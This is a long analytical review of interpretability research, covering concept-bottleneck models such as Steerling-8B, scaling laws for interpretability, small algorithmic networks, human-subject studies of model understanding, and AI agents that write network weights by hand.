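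Greater independence from the side channel lowered accuracy on CelebA by an amount that depended on β. Debot and Marra show this trade-off mostly in charts. They state accuracies only for a model whose final stage is a weighted sum, which scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. When this model decided whether somebody was young, the penalty moved much of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. A loss of 0.19 points is very small for such a change. But this compares the most accurate version of each kind, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost with no side channel at all.

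They also tried dropout, which switches the side channel off at random during training. It made the model more independent only as far as it could without reducing accuracy, and was less effective than the penalty.

### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Guide Labs, a company in San Francisco, has taken the idea much further with Steerling, the language model that Barbiero and colleagues tested. The company trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 1.35 trillion tokens (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it and the drawbacks of the design.

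The last layer of a transformer turns a list of numbers, h, into a score for every token that might come next. In Steerling, h has 4,096 numbers, and a concept module just before the last layer splits it into three lists of the same length:

- The named part is a sum over 33,732 concepts. Each concept has its own list of 4,096 numbers, called its direction, which the module multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1.
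- The unnamed part works the same way, with 101,196 units that the model learns without labels.
- The residual is whatever remains of h.

In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed units are active for each token. Since the last layer is linear, every token's score is the sum of contributions from the named units, the unnamed units and a residual. For instance, the word "court" might get a score of 8, with 2 from named concepts about law, 5 from unnamed units and 1 from the residual. The unnamed units and the residual are both side channels.

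Madsen and colleagues emphasise that this split is exact, but it is exact only because the residual is defined as h minus the other two parts. Adding all three gives back h, so the last layer receives the same numbers it would have received without the module.

So the names can matter only because of how the company trained the model. The training loss penalises wrong concept activations, unnamed units that fail to rebuild the rest of h, and overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Training also applies dropout to the residual. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual after testing a smaller model without it, in which everything had to go through the units. Even with 101,196 unnamed units available, that model's loss was worse from the start, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation (guessing gets 25%), levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%.

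### What the module costs

To measure how the module affects loss, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without it. Autoregressive models predict the next token from the earlier ones. Causal diffusion models, such as Steerling, learn to fill in hidden tokens, working through a text in blocks of 64. For each of four compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable. They then fitted a scaling law, loss = a × Cˢ, where C is the compute and s is the slope. They also fitted a second formula to all the models to estimate the lower limit that the loss would approach with unlimited compute.

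| | Slope | Estimated floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.857 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.193 |
| Causal diffusion | −0.053 | 2.658 |
| Causal diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.942 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module adds a small, fixed amount to the loss. Guide Labs' summary of the work, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes the curves with and without the module as parallel. Its earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, calls this increase a "fixed tax".

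The paper shows the size of the offset only in a chart, and does not state it in nats or convert it into compute. Judging by the slopes, doubling the compute lowers the loss of models with the module by about 5%. A model whose loss was 1% too high would therefore need about 15% more compute to catch up, and one whose loss was 5% too high would need about twice the compute. If the curves are parallel on a logarithmic chart, that multiple is the same at every scale, so a fixed offset could be expensive for a company training a very large model.

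The fitted slopes are not parallel, though. Taken literally, they mean that the gap closes as compute grows, and the floors imply that models with the module would eventually be better by about 0.7 nats, which is hard to believe. Madsen and colleagues plausibly attribute the slopes to a concept library that is far too big for the smallest models. It makes up about 89% of the parameters at the smallest size and 4% in Steerling, so the handicap shrinks as models grow. If so, the small models are a poor guide to the offset in large ones. The floors are also very uncertain, with a 90% interval of about 0.14 to 2.47 for diffusion models with concepts.

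The experiments also cover a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. The budgets they list for the fits run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, and the budgets for models with and without the module overlap over only about a factor of ten. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 250 times the largest of these budgets.

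Extrapolating that far worked fairly well. The formula with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. The simple scaling law predicted 2.25. The better prediction was still 4% too low, and closing that gap would take nearly 1.8 times the compute at the small models' rate of improvement. This comparison tests whether models with the module improve predictably, not how much the module increases the loss at 8 billion parameters, because the company did not train an otherwise identical model without it.

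Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with other companies' models instead. Steerling averaged 51.6% over seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, averaged 57.8%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so Steerling did respectably. It fell further behind after training to follow instructions, averaging 33.6% on a different set of tests, while LLaDA, another diffusion model, averaged 54.7%. Because the models differed in data and compute, and Steerling used a masking schedule that the company later abandoned, we can't tell how much of either gap the module caused.

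### What the four metrics establish

Madsen and colleagues claim that larger models become easier to understand. They base this on four metrics, all of which improved with compute in the smaller models.

| Metric | What it measures | Steerling | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether the model detects the labelled concepts in a passage | 0.002 | 0.002 |
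| Independence loss (lower is better) | Linear overlap between the named and unnamed parts | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of a token's score from named and unnamed units together | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | Whether the tokens that a concept favours match its name | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Steerling's concept loss, which rounds to 0.002, is little evidence that the model recognises concepts. Almost any model would get a low value, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. In a separate check, the company's labelling system assigned about eight concepts to each passage. If that is typical, a model that gave every concept the same probability, about 1 in 4,000, whatever the text, would have a concept loss of about 0.0023.

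Steerling's independence loss of 1.55 is harder to interpret. It is better than the 2.16 predicted by a formula based on compute alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a formula that treats model size and amount of text separately. The second formula fitted the small models much better. The metric would also miss any non-linear overlap between the two parts.

Concept contribution comes closest to measuring whether the concepts decide the answer, but it counts unnamed units as concepts. In the "court" example, it would be (2 + 5)/8 = 0.875, almost exactly Steerling's value. It would still be 0.875 if the unnamed units supplied all 7. Madsen and colleagues do not report the named share separately. In one of their tests, changing only how the model stores its unnamed units raised the metric from about 0.8 to 0.9, while the alignment of the named concepts stayed the same. The formula also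 ignores signs. If the named part adds 10, the unnamed part subtracts 10 and the residual adds 3, the final score of 3 equals the residual, yet concept contribution is 20/23, or 87%.

Known concept alignment is the most informative of the four, since training does not directly reward it. Steerling's average is just below 4, the rating for tokens that mostly fit the name with some noise. The score is also sensitive to something like leakage. For much of the training, the system often replaced the model's concept activations with the correct labels so that they couldn't carry other information. When Madsen and colleagues phased this out completely in a smaller model, alignment stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7. The model still predicted text just as well, so good predictions evidently don't require the names to be right.

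Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* finds that the best way to divide a fixed budget between model size and text also depends on the metric. Larger models did better on concept loss and independence, while more text mainly improved alignment.

### Where the names came from

Models, rather than people, labelled the training text. A language model, Mistral Small, wrote short tags for 44 million passages, giving about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. Mistral then named the remaining clusters, and repeated merging left the 33,732 concepts, which include a small number of labels for things like tone. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages. Mistral scored its assignments on held-out passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means a concept is moderately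 present. Mistral also rated how well Steerling's tokens matched the concept names it had written.

In one study, Madsen and colleagues showed nine people lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, covering 100 concepts in all. The participants found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent or noisy. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Mistral's names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants scored 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the names suit the groups of passages, but the study did not test Steerling's units.

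Steering is a more direct test of the units. Madsen and colleagues add a concept's direction to the model's internal numbers and see whether the text changes to match. On a scale from 0 to 2, a language model rated the presence of the chosen concept at 0.03 without steering and 1.07 with it, so the directions can influence the output. But about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. After they trained the model to respond to steering and made other changes, the rating rose to 1.25. However, a model can learn to respond to an added direction without relying on that direction in its ordinary predictions.

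A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises a similar worry, that training units to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts do not affect its decisions. The named part does enter every token's score, so the worry is about how much it contributes, and Madsen and colleagues do not report that figure.

Outsiders have done little to find out. In Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, a developer ran the model on a desktop machine but didn't evaluate its interpretability. The closest to an independent test is the experiment by Barbiero and colleagues described earlier, in which about 500 concepts accounted for nearly all of the predictions. It was not entirely independent, because Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for comments on their paper. Guide Labs has released the model, so anyone with suitable hardware could apply Debot and Marra's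 method to it. They would fix the unnamed units and the residual at their averages and count how often the predicted token stays the same.

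## Testing whether a reader can use the structure

Named units, few connections and a low complexity score are easy-to-measure proxies for interpretability. People want interpretable networks so that they can do things like predict a network's outputs, notice its mistakes or build another network that works the same way. Researchers can test directly whether a reader can do these things by giving them the network, or a description of it, and setting a task.

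### Where the stand-ins mislead

A low parameter count does not guarantee that anyone can understand a network. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time, and each hidden neuron applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the new number and the hidden neurons' previous values.

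ARC wrote an exact solution by hand for a list of two numbers, a and b. After reading both numbers, its two neurons hold ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b). For the list (3, 1) they hold 0 and 2, which shows that the second number is smaller. A trained network, also with ten parameters, had a messier solution. To explain why it is almost always right, ARC had to check its behaviour in six regions of possible inputs. Larger trained networks were much harder to explain.

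| Length of list | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

Under ARC's strict standard, an explanation must account for the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on sample lists. But ARC also built a network by hand for lists of ten numbers, with 22 hidden neurons and therefore 726 parameters. It is 99% accurate, and its designers know how it works. This network is bigger than the one to be explained, but it is also more accurate and easier to understand.

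The 432-parameter network also shows that a small circuit can make a whole network seem more readable than it is. Five of its 16 neurons form a nearly isolated group, and ARC could state what each one computes. One of them computes the largest number up to the one before last. But most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC could not extend the explanation to them. Hilton (2026) still called such networks "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" in the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

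The complexity penalty was a misleading guide to interpretability in the hypernetwork experiment, where random weights added nothing to the measured complexity. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) provides some evidence that complexity can stand in for interpretability. In that study, 73 people compared optimal solutions to combinatorial problems, and their judgements of which solutions were interpretable were significantly linked to the solutions' complexity. But those judgements are preferences, and people may prefer a solution they can't use.

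For most of the networks described so far, the main evidence of interpretability is the designers' own reading. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that experts' explanations of circuits can be subjective, and that an AI system that reproduces them may have memorised published results. A large set of experiments showed that designers can also be wrong about what other people will do with a model.

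### People who could see the weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some used a two-feature model, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others used an eight-feature model. Within each group, only some could see the weights. The models gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the models.

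In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two weights predicted the model's output best. The test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups, and about 1.0 lower in the second experiment, with 750 people. But people who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights, although many researchers would call an eight-term linear model interpretable without testing it.

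Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also expected people to follow the two-feature model, whose workings were visible, more closely than the eight-feature model, whose workings were hidden. They found no significant difference, and participants would have done better on average by copying either model.

The researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Most surprisingly, in three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not, by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The exception was the third experiment, in which 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, with 800 people, the disadvantage essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms. The researchers think the weights distracted people from the apartment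 itself.

Yet they had chosen that apartment by reading the weights. They saw that the model gave bathrooms a very large weight and worked out where this would cause a bad estimate, much as the OpenAI researchers predicted a mistake from their bracket circuit. Visible weights may therefore help someone looking for failures more than someone making routine estimates. The participants were members of the public and the model was linear, so the results don't show how well an engineer would do with a small neural network.

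### Rules, weights and curves

Later experiments suggest that the best form for a model depends on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) collected 27,600 answers from 340 people who predicted a neural network's judgements about wine or mushrooms. The researchers showed them the weights of a linear model, the rules of a decision tree, or both. Weights helped most with wine, where the attributes have roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms. People were significantly less accurate when they had to remember the rules than when they could read them. They also found it harder to flip the network's answer by changing an attribute than to predict the answer.

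This is a problem for anyone who measures interpretability by the size of a tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, for example, treats limiting a tree's depth as enough to ensure that people can work through it. But the rules and weights in the experiment were post hoc approximations of a network, so the results concern how people use each format, not models that are interpretable by construction.

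*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) does test a model of that kind. The model adds up one curve per feature, like a generalised additive model, but can switch between curves. In predicting bicycle rentals, it uses one curve for the hour of the day on working days, with peaks at commuting times, and another on days off. A standard model with terms for pairs of features spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven heatmaps. The switching model closed 83% of the gap in error between a plain additive model and the one with heatmaps. In a study, 25 people also answered questions more accurately from its curves than from heatmaps. The study is small, but it is unusual in measuring both the model's accuracy and how well people could use it.

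Not every study with human participants measures understanding. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people look at a decision tree and work out which move it makes in the game Ms. Pac-Man, which tests whether they can run the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) tests whether people choose to rely on a model's predictions, which they can do without understanding the model.

Correctly predicting a model's output can be weak evidence that a reader can use its structure. Someone who can identify birds will agree with an accurate bird classifier most of the time without knowing how it works. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) therefore scores agreement with the model separately from identifying the bird. Cases the model gets wrong are the most informative, because knowledge of birds no longer helps the reader predict its answer.

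### AI models as readers

Experiments with people are slow, so some researchers use AI models as readers instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes training one model to imitate another, with and without explanations, and using the improvement to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people.

*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 tests in which GPT-4o, a language model, is given only a printed description of a fitted model and must answer questions about it. For the equation y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01, one question asks for the prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, which is 5.97. In the paper's illustration, GPT-4o fails the reverse question, which asks what input would produce a given output, although the equation contains all the information needed. People also found reverse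 questions harder.

On 157 tests held back for the final evaluation, linear regression scored 0.69 and a small decision tree 0.66, while TabPFN, an accurate neural network for tabular data, scored 0.17. Singh and colleagues then had AI agents design new models that would predict well and pass the tests. One scored 0.71 and predicted almost as well as TabPFN. These tests are a better measure than counting terms, since they apply to any model and require the reader to do something. But the score also depends on how helpfully a model's text is written. The researchers aimed for models that AI agents could interpret, and did not test whether people could use them.

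### Networks written by an AI agent

Mehta and colleagues went further and had AI agents write whole networks. In their method, interpretable weight-space programming, an agent writes code that sets every weight of a network. The agent may not use training of any kind. After each attempt, a fixed program measures the network's accuracy, and the agent revises its code. The agent's instructions are to aim first for accuracy and then for a structure that people can understand.

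The agents, three versions of Anthropic's Claude, each did every task twice. There were 13 algorithmic tasks, such as multiplying five-digit numbers and sorting digits, and four language tasks. In all 26 of its runs on the algorithmic tasks, the strongest agent, Opus 5.5, reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. It usually did so early in the run and used its remaining attempts to make the network smaller. Its smallest exact networks had a median of 166 parameters, compared with 41,600 for Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for Haiku 5.5.

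One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The network repeats the same step 1,000 times, replacing the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, the smaller of A and B), which preserves the greatest common divisor. Starting from (84, 36), it goes through (48, 36), (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12) and (0, 12) to reach (12, 0), so the answer is 12. Each step needs only three ReLU neurons. The difference is ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A), as in the two-neuron network for absolute values, and the smaller number is ReLU(A) − ReLU(A − B).

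Opus also found a more compact network for the same task, but it is harder to follow. It folds A back and forth at multiples of B on four different scales, and ends up alternating between two states whose sum is the answer. The smallest multiplication network relies on such extreme numbers that it fails at the usual 32-bit precision. Parameter count is a poor guide to how easy a network is to understand, even among networks that an agent wrote to be readable. Mehta and colleagues told the agents that it was a proxy for the real aim of "human-understandable structure in the weights".

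The language tasks went less well. Opus's networks classified 87.3% of questions correctly by type, using a hand-written list of about 400 keyword patterns. They did worse at judging whether two sentences meant the same thing than if they had always given the most common answer. No short exact algorithm is known for such tasks, so the agents fell back on word lists and crude rules, and their networks stayed near 190,000 parameters.

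The researchers also used the method to predict brain activity. The agent wrote the features and an ordinary regression learned how to combine them, so only the features were untrained. For people looking at photographs, the best model computed 9,996 features using 14 kinds of operation, such as measuring how sharply contours bend. The researchers tested it on a dataset that the agent had not used and measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

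| Model | Early visual areas | Later visual areas |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier interpretable model | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Agent-written model | 0.443 | 0.317 |

AlexNet, a trained image network, did about as well as the agent's model in the early areas but better in the later ones, where it reached 0.391. The agent's model is a clear improvement on earlier interpretable models, but it still loses accuracy in the later areas, which respond to more complex things such as faces.

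In another of their experiments, being able to read the model helped the researchers find a flaw in the data. While an agent was building a model of how the brain responds to stories, the correlation jumped from 0.067 to 0.104 in a single step. The researchers read the new features and found that they recorded only how far into the story each word came, and nothing about its meaning. Brain signals were unusually high at the start of each scan and unusually low at the end, whatever the story was. A black-box model could have exploited the same flaw without anyone noticing.

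### Rebuilding a network from 200 words

To test whether the networks were understandable, Mehta and colleagues had Opus describe the best network for each task in at most 200 words. A fresh session of Opus, with no memory of the original, then built a network from the description. As a control, another session got the task without the description.

Every rebuilt network for the algorithmic tasks was 100% accurate, but so was every control. Opus can solve these tasks without the descriptions, so accuracy can't be used to test whether the descriptions helped. Network size is a better measure. Rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while the controls had 2,043 times as many. This comparison still overstates how much the descriptions helped, because nothing required the controls to be compact. A control instructed to use as few parameters as possible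 would show how much of the difference comes from knowing the algorithm.

The language tasks are a better test because the original networks make mistakes that a rebuilt version can reproduce. The rebuilt networks' errors had a correlation of 0.74 with the originals' errors, compared with 0.51 for controls. The descriptions evidently conveyed something about how the originals worked beyond what the task implied.

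For the model of the visual areas, a 185-word description was only partly successful. Four versions rebuilt from it had an average correlation with brain responses of 0.451, compared with 0.488 for the original and 0.430 for a standard set of filters. The rebuilt models recovered only 37% of the original's improvement over the filters. They also agreed more with one another than with the original, so the sessions had apparently shared an interpretation of the text that differed from what the code did.

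The main weakness of the test is that Opus described the networks and rebuilt them, and had also written the networks for the algorithmic and language tasks. A phrase that is enough for Opus may not be enough for a person or a different AI model, and the researchers did not ask people to try. Opus also wrote its descriptions from the programs that set the weights, and one description repeats a claim in the file that the network makes no errors. The test therefore shows that Opus can summarise a program it might have written itself, which is much easier than working out an algorithm from a table of numbers.

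Known algorithms make the task easier still. A description that mentions Euclid's method for finding common divisors can leave out most of the details because the reader already knows them. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their agents combine familiar ideas and do not invent new computational principles. The hypernetwork of Liao and colleagues had no textbook methods to draw on, and it produced the pudding algorithm, which the researchers had not expected. Rebuilding a network like that would be a more demanding test of a description, since the reader would have less prior knowledge to use. But somebody would first have to discover what the network does. Liao and colleagues did this by studying drawings of the weights, whereas the agents started with an explanation and wrote weights to match it.
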